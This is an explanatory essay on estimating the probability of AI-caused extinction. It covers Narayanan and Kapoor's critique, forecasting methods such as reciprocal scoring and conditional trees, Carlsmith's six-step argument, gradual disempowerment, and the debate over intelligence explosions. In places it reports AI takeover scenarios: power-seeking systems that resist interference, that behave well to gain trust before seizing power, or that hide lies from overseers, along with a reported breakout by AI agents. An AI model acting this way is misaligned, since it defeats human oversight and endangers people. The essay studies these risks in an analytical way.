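### Failed predictions of the end of the world

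Many people dismiss warnings about AI because all earlier predictions of doomsday were wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology was another failed prediction of doomsday.

The list shows that people often predict disaster when none is coming, so a prediction alone is weak evidence that disaster will happen. But unreliable warnings aren't evidence of safety either. A history of false alarms is a reason to set the warnings aside and look for direct evidence of danger.

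Miller's failed prediction has no obvious bearing on forecasts by people who build and test AI, because he worked from the Bible. Ehrlich is a better comparison, because he was a scientist extrapolating from trends, and he underestimated how well farmers and governments would respond. Anyone who thinks people will fail to control AI should take that mistake seriously. But a sceptic who cites failed forecasts of disaster must also accept that people have repeatedly said machines would not soon do something that machines then did. By the same reasoning, we should distrust anyone who is confident that AI will remain too weak to be dangerous.

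If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would survive to record it. Suppose that on each of a hundred planets, someone warns that a new technology will kill everyone. If the warning is right on fifty of them, historians on the other fifty will find that every such warning in their history was false. Historians on the surviving planets would find the same if only one planet had died. They therefore can't tell from this record alone whether the danger was 50% or 1%.

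Philosophers disagree about whether the historians may also count their own survival as evidence. If they may, surviving one 10% risk is almost no evidence that the forecast was too high, but surviving many is stronger evidence. The chance of surviving twenty independent 10% risks is only about 12% (0.9²⁰), so surviving all twenty would suggest that the forecasters had exaggerated.

This peculiarity excuses fewer failures than it might seem to. People survive famines, so there would have been witnesses if Ehrlich's forecast had come true. Even a forecast of extinction usually depends on earlier steps that people can observe. Yudkowsky's forecast about 2010, for example, was visibly wrong because the nanotechnology never appeared. Forecasts about AI can fail in the same way. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2036, everyone will be able to see that the people who expected one by then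 were wrong, whether or not it would have been dangerous.

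## Can anyone give a meaningful probability for an event that has never happened?

Someone who correctly predicted every advance up to superintelligence would still have no record of predicting what superintelligence does to people. Partly for this reason, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without seeing the evidence for it, and they think extinction estimates should be held to the same standard.

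Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, object to the use of such forecasts in public policy. A ban on releasing AI models for free download, for example, would burden people who may reasonably reject the belief behind it, so a government would owe them an explanation of the probability it relied on. They don't object to researchers and companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

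### Frequencies, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The most common is a base rate. This works well for car insurance, since choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimated risk by only 20%. Political events are harder to classify. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but forecasters could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

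A well-tested model can give a meaningful probability for an event nobody has seen, provided that the same physics governs the cases people have seen. For example, nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the risk of one. They extrapolate the frequency of larger impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

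AI has no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than asteroid physics. The method is also irrelevant to whether people could control AGI.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of discussion, the middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%, a 48-fold range. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models. Some participants imagined an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, while others thought AI would look for resources in space and leave humans alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust the participants' speculation more than anyone else's.

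They accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, so evidence does bear on whether capable AI will arrive. Their argument is stronger for the other two parts of the forecast, whether that AI would act against human interests and whether people would fail to stop it. If the probability of capable AI is 80% and the other two probabilities multiplied together could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, the final answer could be anywhere from 0.08% to 40%. Better forecasts of AI progress would hardly narrow that range.

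### Can a track record detect exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster can't explain her probability for a very rare event, her record gives little reason to trust it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give a one-in-a-million disaster a probability of 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they would need about a trillion forecasts each before F was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Their methods differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those the expected difference in score is at most 0.0001.

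The number is so large because the test mixes rare events with ordinary ones. An examiner could instead look only at the events to which G gave 1%. If she were well calibrated, the chance that none of 300 such independent events happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred forecasts would be enough to reveal a large exaggeration. But those forecasts would have to be about other subjects, such as bank failures or earthquakes, and someone who exaggerates those risks may not exaggerate the risk from AI.

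Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring can encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to stay well above zero. They don't examine reasons forecasters might estimate too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is about who must justify a policy, so it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

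### Would it be better to give no number?

Geoffrey Hinton, who has given several probabilities himself, seems to agree that they have little basis. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford quoted this with approval in *The problem with P(doom)* (October 2026). He wrote that forecasters usually earn trust by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens, but that this method is unsatisfactory when the event is everyone's death.

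Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be much use. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. Buyers turned to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government given a p(doom) of 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses, hacked power grids or AI systems that slowly take over its own ministries. This is a good reason to describe the routes to disaster as well as giving a number, but the number still matters for deciding how much to spend on blocking those routes.

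One reply to both criticisms is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a flood wall is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood is above 2%. A town that rejects the wall because floods seem too unlikely is treating the chance as below 2%, even if nobody on the council states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected beneath their essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

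An unknown probability is also not necessarily near zero. People give a low probability to an alien landing because nothing in recorded history suggests that aliens are coming, but several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. The lack of a method for calculating the danger counts against LeCun's figure of effectively zero as much as against Hubinger's 10%.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. This argument applies to forecasts of AI progress, but not of extinction.

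### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster can admit how little she knows by giving a range. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, meaning the set of all probabilities that her evidence does not rule out. If an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing a red ball is exactly 30%, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0% to 70%. Someone who answered "35%" for black would hide how much less she knows about the black balls than about the red ones.

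One person FRI interviewed put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at ">0.1%, <50%". Even a range this wide can be enough to settle some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk to 8 billion people. The table shows the average cost per life saved.

| Probability of extinction | Measure costing $10 billion | Measure costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 | $25,000 |
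| 0.1% | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
| One in a million | $12.5 million | $12.5 billion |

American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. The cheaper measure is therefore clearly worth its cost anywhere in the interviewee's range, while the expensive one is clearly worth it at the top of the range and doubtful at the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and still help if the risk is negligible.

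But the lower end of the range is as hard to justify as a single number. If the risk could be as low as one in a million, it is doubtful that even the cheaper measure is worthwhile. The assumption that it would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when the stakes are billions of lives, even a tiny probability can seem to justify drastic policies, as in Pascal's argument that a slim chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

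Another way to express uncertainty is to say how plausible each part of the range is. Bates took this approach in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* because he thought a mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If someone finds risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, her mean is 5.05%, which matches neither estimate. That is still the right figure for a single bet, but it doesn't show how much she would gain by finding out which estimate is correct.

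### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Forecasting researchers have looked for ways to test at least part of a long-term forecast before its deadline. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such method for questions that nobody can resolve. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, each person can best predict that team's median by doing the same.

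The scheme works only if forecasters expect this of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write down zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing her answer. But if they know that at least one of them always does serious research, and they expect that research to lead everyone to the same figure, copying a lazy guess would no longer win them the prize.

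In June 2021 the team tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. One group could win money for being close to the truth, a second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third in a random draw. The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group rewarded for the truth, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the random draw. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding the truth but still beat the random draw.

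These results show that the method can make people try harder and become more accurate when good information is available. For AI extinction there is much less to find, and the forecasters may all be wrong in the same direction. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × her own estimate + π × her guess at the others' average) / (α + π)

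where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Suppose she believes the risk is 5%, expects the others to average 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize. She should then answer (5% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 2%. If the others are too optimistic, the method pays her to hide what she knows.

Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect people with strong track records to be biased, but on AI they have been. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who had foreseen that progress would have lost money by giving an honest forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that, because the XPT's medians are published, participants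 in a future tournament could score well by starting from 0.38% and barely moving.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which asks participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this well were less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did worst. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps people who understand their opponents' arguments find the risk smaller. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, which leads to the smallest errors for those whose views are near the middle. The median forecasts for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so in both groups the best predictors were closer to the middle than the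 worst. Reciprocal scoring can therefore measure how well someone knows what other forecasters think, but not whether that person's own forecasts are right.

### Finding events that would change the estimate

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for FRI. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and had a small group of forecasters rate the most promising ones.

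A question is valuable if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind. To measure how far an estimate moves when it changes from p to q, the team used a standard formula from information theory:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of a question is the average movement, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, current risk) + P(no) × D(risk if no, current risk)

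Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5%. She gives event A, a serious attempt by an AI to escape its developers, a 20% chance by 2030, and would raise her extinction estimate to 15% if it happened. If it didn't happen, she would have to lower her estimate to 2.5%, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Event B, an AI seizing a nuclear arsenal, would raise her estimate to 90%, but she gives it only a 0.1% chance. A question whose answer settled whether extinction will happen would have a value of 0.199, the maximum for someone who starts at 5%.

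| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 20% | 0.1% |
| Extinction risk if it happens | 15% | 90% |
| Extinction risk if it does not | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Value of the question | 0.020 | 0.0024 |
| Share of the maximum | 10% | 1.2% |

Event A is better for her to watch for than event B. Event B is far more alarming, but it almost certainly won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing from its not happening.

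Among the questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would kill many people and the response would be ineffectual, but even this was worth only 6.3% of the maximum. Both superforecasters and experts gave the highest rating for 2030 to a question about AI systems restricting many people's lives, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting. If that happened, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate by 13.4 and the experts by 1.9. Applying these factors to each group's average estimate would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 32%. The experts' estimate would then be nine or ten times the superforecasters', down from 67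 times.

These averages come from eight superforecasters and at most six experts per question, so one enthusiastic respondent can raise a question's rating a lot. The method also depends on people correctly predicting how they would change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether those predictions were right.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency right away. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if that event happens, has to put extinction at 0.5% or more. If she has said 0.1%, she has contradicted herself. Survey respondents who did this were asked to revise their answers. Conditional trees can therefore expose forecasters who are inconsistent or who refuse to learn from events. But a consistent forecaster who updates exactly as promised may still be wrong about how much an event should change her mind.

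### Scoring forecasts of smaller harms

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored within a few years, as with LEAP's question about AI events that kill at least 50 people. The Forecasting Research Institute began producing such forecasts automatically in September 2026. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a public dashboard on which advanced AI models forecast disasters every week. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of four models' forecasts.

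*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 10 September the models put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A few months earlier, LEAP's experts had given lower median forecasts on a similar question, at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The experts' figures did not assume any particular speed of AI progress, unlike their forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

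AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting, and in July one matched superforecasters on a test that FRI runs. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, FRI had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the researchers Alexander spoke to thought that models were still behind the best superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional questions to estimate how risk depends on AI progress. Alexander also notes that models have underestimated that progress. In the summer of 2026, they and the best human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIRO's figures are also not fully independent of human opinion, because models that read the web may repeat estimates that people have published there.

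A few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence for or against AIRO's 0.47%. AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms are more useful for judging forecasters. They cover AI-related incidents at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, over periods as short as six months. A forecaster who repeatedly expects many more such incidents than occur is probably overestimating how dangerous AI is at present.

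Whether that person is also exaggerating the risk of extinction depends on how similar small and large AI disasters are. Small asteroids are a guide to large ones because both obey the same physics and public alarm doesn't change their paths. A chatbot that gives fatal medical advice and a superintelligence that seizes power may have little in common. More small disasters could reduce the risk of extinction if, as some of LEAP's experts expect, they prompt governments to act. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study seem to have had this in mind, since they would have multiplied their estimate by 23 if AI killed many people and the response was ineffectual. A count of deaths and damage doesn't measure how people respond.

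## Do the arguments support the probabilities?

A forecaster without a base rate or tested model can still set out her reasons step by step, so readers can see which step they doubt. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities together.

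### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Money, computers and influence help with almost any objective, so a system with a badly chosen objective might try to get them and to stop people from interfering, even if it is not hostile.

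Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 21% |
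| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But he gave the third step only 40%, because a system has to behave well only in the situations it meets, and training that strongly penalises visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. He also expected smaller failures to alert people before one caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. However, he doubted that every company and government would be careful, and thought the careless ones would put pressure on the rest to keep up.

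Small changes to these numbers make a large difference to the product. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 12%,

and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on such questions, so a reader who agrees with all of Carlsmith's reasoning could reasonably end up at 2% or 12%. When he tried low and high values himself, he got anything from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

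In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the notes announcing the change, but he must have become more pessimistic about something besides the pace of AI progress. If he had become certain that capable systems would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, the product of his six probabilities would have risen only to 7.9%. Adding the percentage point or two he had suggested for similar disasters that don't fit all six steps would still leave the total just under 10%.

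### Too many steps, or too few routes

Splitting a claim into steps can make it look less likely than it is. Many people hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%, even when it is almost certain, and ten steps at 90% multiply to only about 35%. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

People also tend to forget how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a disaster requires three failures. Each failure has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each looks like a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is the average for the two cases:

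(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%.

After two failures, control is very probably hard, so the chance of a third is about 76%. Someone who still puts it at 50% has not really imagined that the first two happened.

Carlsmith knew about both problems and tried a version with three steps instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he admitted, he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer steps can also mislead, because a single vivid story can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. People make this mistake when they judge a flood caused by an earthquake to be more likely than a flood from any cause.

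Carlsmith's total is also too low because it counts only catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power. It leaves out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or a faulty system causes a catastrophe without seeking power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from AI, if his six probabilities are right.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025), sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intends it, and illustrates each category with a story. Tsimerman, a mathematician, announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

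| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Drone fleets retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
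| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works |
| AI systems | AI takes over the internet and many robots, wins a war, and later uses living things as raw material |

Only the story about AI systems closely resembles Carlsmith's argument. If someone gives that route 5% and each of the other four 1%, and the routes are independent, the total is

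1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 8.7%.

The 1% figures are only an illustration, since Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. Their five categories cover every possible case of AI-driven killing on this scale, but they would do so even if every such case were very unlikely. Each of their stories has more steps than Carlsmith's argument, and even a convincing story may contain several steps that could fail.

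### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how humans could also lose power without anyone being killed. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Humanity could therefore lose its influence over the economy, politics and culture through many choices that each seemed sensible.

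In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly. Carlsmith's argument does not cover it, because gradual disempowerment can happen without any system seeking power in an unintended way or causing a trillion dollars of damage. Someone confident that engineers will solve alignment should therefore lower her estimate of the probability of an AI takeover, but not necessarily of gradual disempowerment.

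If people lose influence gradually, they have time to object. While they still have votes and property, they can tax AI companies, reserve certain decisions for humans or share out the profits. But AI may be making many of them richer during that time, so they may see little reason to act. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintended killing, voters welcome AI politicians because the economy improves. The argument makes gradual disempowerment plausible, but it does not show that people would fail to act for decades. It also supports a forecast of disempowerment better than one of extinction, since a society that no longer needs people may still keep them alive.

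### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its title is a conditional forecast, in which "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Bensinger and colleagues, who include both men, gave the main premises in a separate text:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
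3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

The claim that AI will keep improving beyond human level is well supported. In the board game Go, AI went in only a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives two reasons to expect AI systems to have goals: companies will want systems that pursue goals because they are useful, and training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it.

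Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI could end up with the wrong goals because of how developers make it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in code, and they can't reliably tell from the numbers what it is trying to achieve. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception and calorie-free sweetener. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to care about something that accompanied helpfulness during training. Once powerful enough, it could pursue that thing in ways that leave no room for humans.

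The book adds that nobody would get a second try. Engineers usually make technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody would be left to study the failure of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Countries deter one another with threats because each can do the other serious harm, but *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, a reply to commentators on an earlier paper, points out that deterrence may not work against AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

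Near-certainty requires every premise to be almost certain. For the probabilities of the four premises to multiply to 95%, they have to average 98.7%. Near-certainty depends mostly on the premise about wrong goals, because it is the most open to doubt. If that premise is 40% likely and the other three are each 99% likely, the result is 39%. The 40% is Carlsmith's figure for a related question, but he was considering systems that might be much weaker than a superintelligence, and the goals of weaker systems may be easier to control.

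The comparison with evolution shows that a process can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selected for, but it is weaker evidence that this will happen almost every time. Developers can inspect an AI, notice a problem and change their methods, which evolution could not do with brains. Carlsmith made a similar point about the claim that AI will treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees. People can control much of how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

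Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method that works on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to escape. Carlsmith shares part of this worry. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch, and a more capable system will be better at telling which lies those are. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, by Yudkowsky, Soares (under the username So8res) and Sabien (2026), describes how AI agents broke out of OpenAI's systems that summer and hacked other companies. Such incidents are evidence that developers don't fully control the goals of present systems, but not that every future attempt to control them will fail.

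The argument that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals is therefore strong enough to make a catastrophe a serious possibility if companies build one soon. But neither the comparison with evolution nor the lack of a second try justifies raising "very likely" to 98% or more. Yudkowsky's history of overconfident predictions is another reason not to accept such a figure on his judgement alone.

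### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. An invention has little effect until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. In hospitals, courts and power plants, where mistakes can do serious harm, safety rules slow adoption further.

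Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little damage if its owner gives it few permissions, so people can stay in control without perfectly aligning it. They can audit AI systems, monitor them, limit their access to other machines and shut them down automatically when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put an AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at lesser tasks. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would probably have failed much earlier.

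This view belongs to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the replacement doctrine. Its proponents expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power between countries. Even those who expect nearly complete automation think humans will still take part in the economy as owners and consumers.

Slow adoption and many layers of control are good reasons to reject near-certainty. In Carlsmith's terms, they reduce the chance that a power-seeking AI does great damage, and the chance that the damage grows until humans cannot recover. But each has a weakness. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, long before hospitals or factories adopt it. A system that can break into other computers doesn't have to wait for its owner to give it access. A record of good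 behaviour is reassuring only if the system would not behave well just to gain trust, and Carlsmith warned that a system with long-term goals might wait until a bid for power was likely to succeed.

Slow adoption of AI would not by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control by handing over their work and decisions to AI. If they do this over fifty years instead of five, they have more time to notice, but they may still lose control.

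### Could AI improve itself rapidly?

Many arguments for catastrophe include an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI ever faster until people can't keep up. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that such growth is unlikely to last, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process can also go no faster than its slowest essential part, so automating most of a research project may not speed it up much. Computing power has physical limits, and even exponential growth in it has often produced only steady gains in what computers can do.

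Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, address most of these objections. They include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They measure whether ideas become harder to find too quickly for growth to accelerate, using a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. In a simple model, each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient. If AI does all the research, the same computers can then run 2^r times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

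2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r).

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and progress slows, as Thorstad expects. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and at 1.9 it takes 46% less. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, AI would be improving at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

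Those are demanding conditions. The estimates of r come from limited data and are very uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. The little evidence available suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. A single training run can also take three months or more, however quickly AI thinks of ideas for the next one.

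Progress in 2026 has weakened some parts of the sceptical case more than others. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is now hard to argue that bottlenecks will stop AI from speeding up AI research at all. But Thorstad's objection is to the claim that growth will keep accelerating, and a doubling of speed while humans still do essential work doesn't show that it will. Chan and colleagues think that the gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

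Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption has held up better. AI is unusually easy to use at AI companies, because the work is digital, results are often easy to check and staff know the tools. Faster progress there does not show that hospitals or armies will change as quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

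Worried forecasters think faster research makes it more likely that very capable AI will arrive soon. They also think it gives people less time to learn from early failures, and fewer chances to notice problems if AI does most of the work on its successors. But faster research gives little evidence about whether those successors will have dangerous goals, the premise that near-certain forecasts most depend on. AI could also speed up safety research. Disproving the intelligence explosion would not refute Carlsmith's argument, because he deliberately did not assume one.

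### Following an objection to the end

Outsiders can't settle these disputes, but they can check how well the replies answer each objection. Gowers says he once relied on an objection without checking this. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was not clear AI had any. He now thinks this argument was too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

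The first reply to his objection is that a chess program can take your queen without having feelings about winning. The argument requires only that a system pick actions that lead to a result, and companies want AI that does this because it is useful.

A sceptic can answer that a chess program has never tried to stop anyone from switching it off. An AI with a small task and a short deadline gains little from power. Companies might also get most of what they want from collections of specialised systems that make no broad plans. This possibility is the main reason Carlsmith gave 80% instead of 100% to the step in his argument about incentives.

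People who worry about AI can reply that customers want it to handle longer and broader tasks, and that companies already sell agents that work for hours on their own. Sceptics can answer that working for hours on someone else's task is different from having a lasting goal of one's own.

The objection that "AI has no wants" now amounts to the weaker claim that useful AI may not develop broad, long-term goals. That claim is a reason to lower one probability in the chain but not to set it to zero, so it doesn't rule out the risk as the original objection seemed to. An outsider can see this without knowing how to train a model.

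The same test applies to arguments for worry. One such argument is that training will produce the wrong goals because evolution did. A common reply is that developers can inspect and correct AI. But they may not see what needs correcting, so the disagreement comes down to how good their tools will be. This also supports a probability somewhere between the extremes.

Gowers also admits that he took so long to look into the danger because he was afraid that believing in it would give him a duty to do something about it. He put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares' book partly for that reason, then finished it within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. People may reject a conclusion because it frightens them. They may also accept one because their friends do, a problem Carlsmith admitted to, since the people he talked to most about AI were mostly worried about it.

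### The range the arguments allow

Carlsmith's six steps also show what a moderate sceptic and a moderate worrier would have to believe. Both can give the first two steps high probabilities, because companies are now openly building AI that plans and acts. The numbers for the next three steps are illustrative, but a reasonable person could defend each of them with the arguments above.

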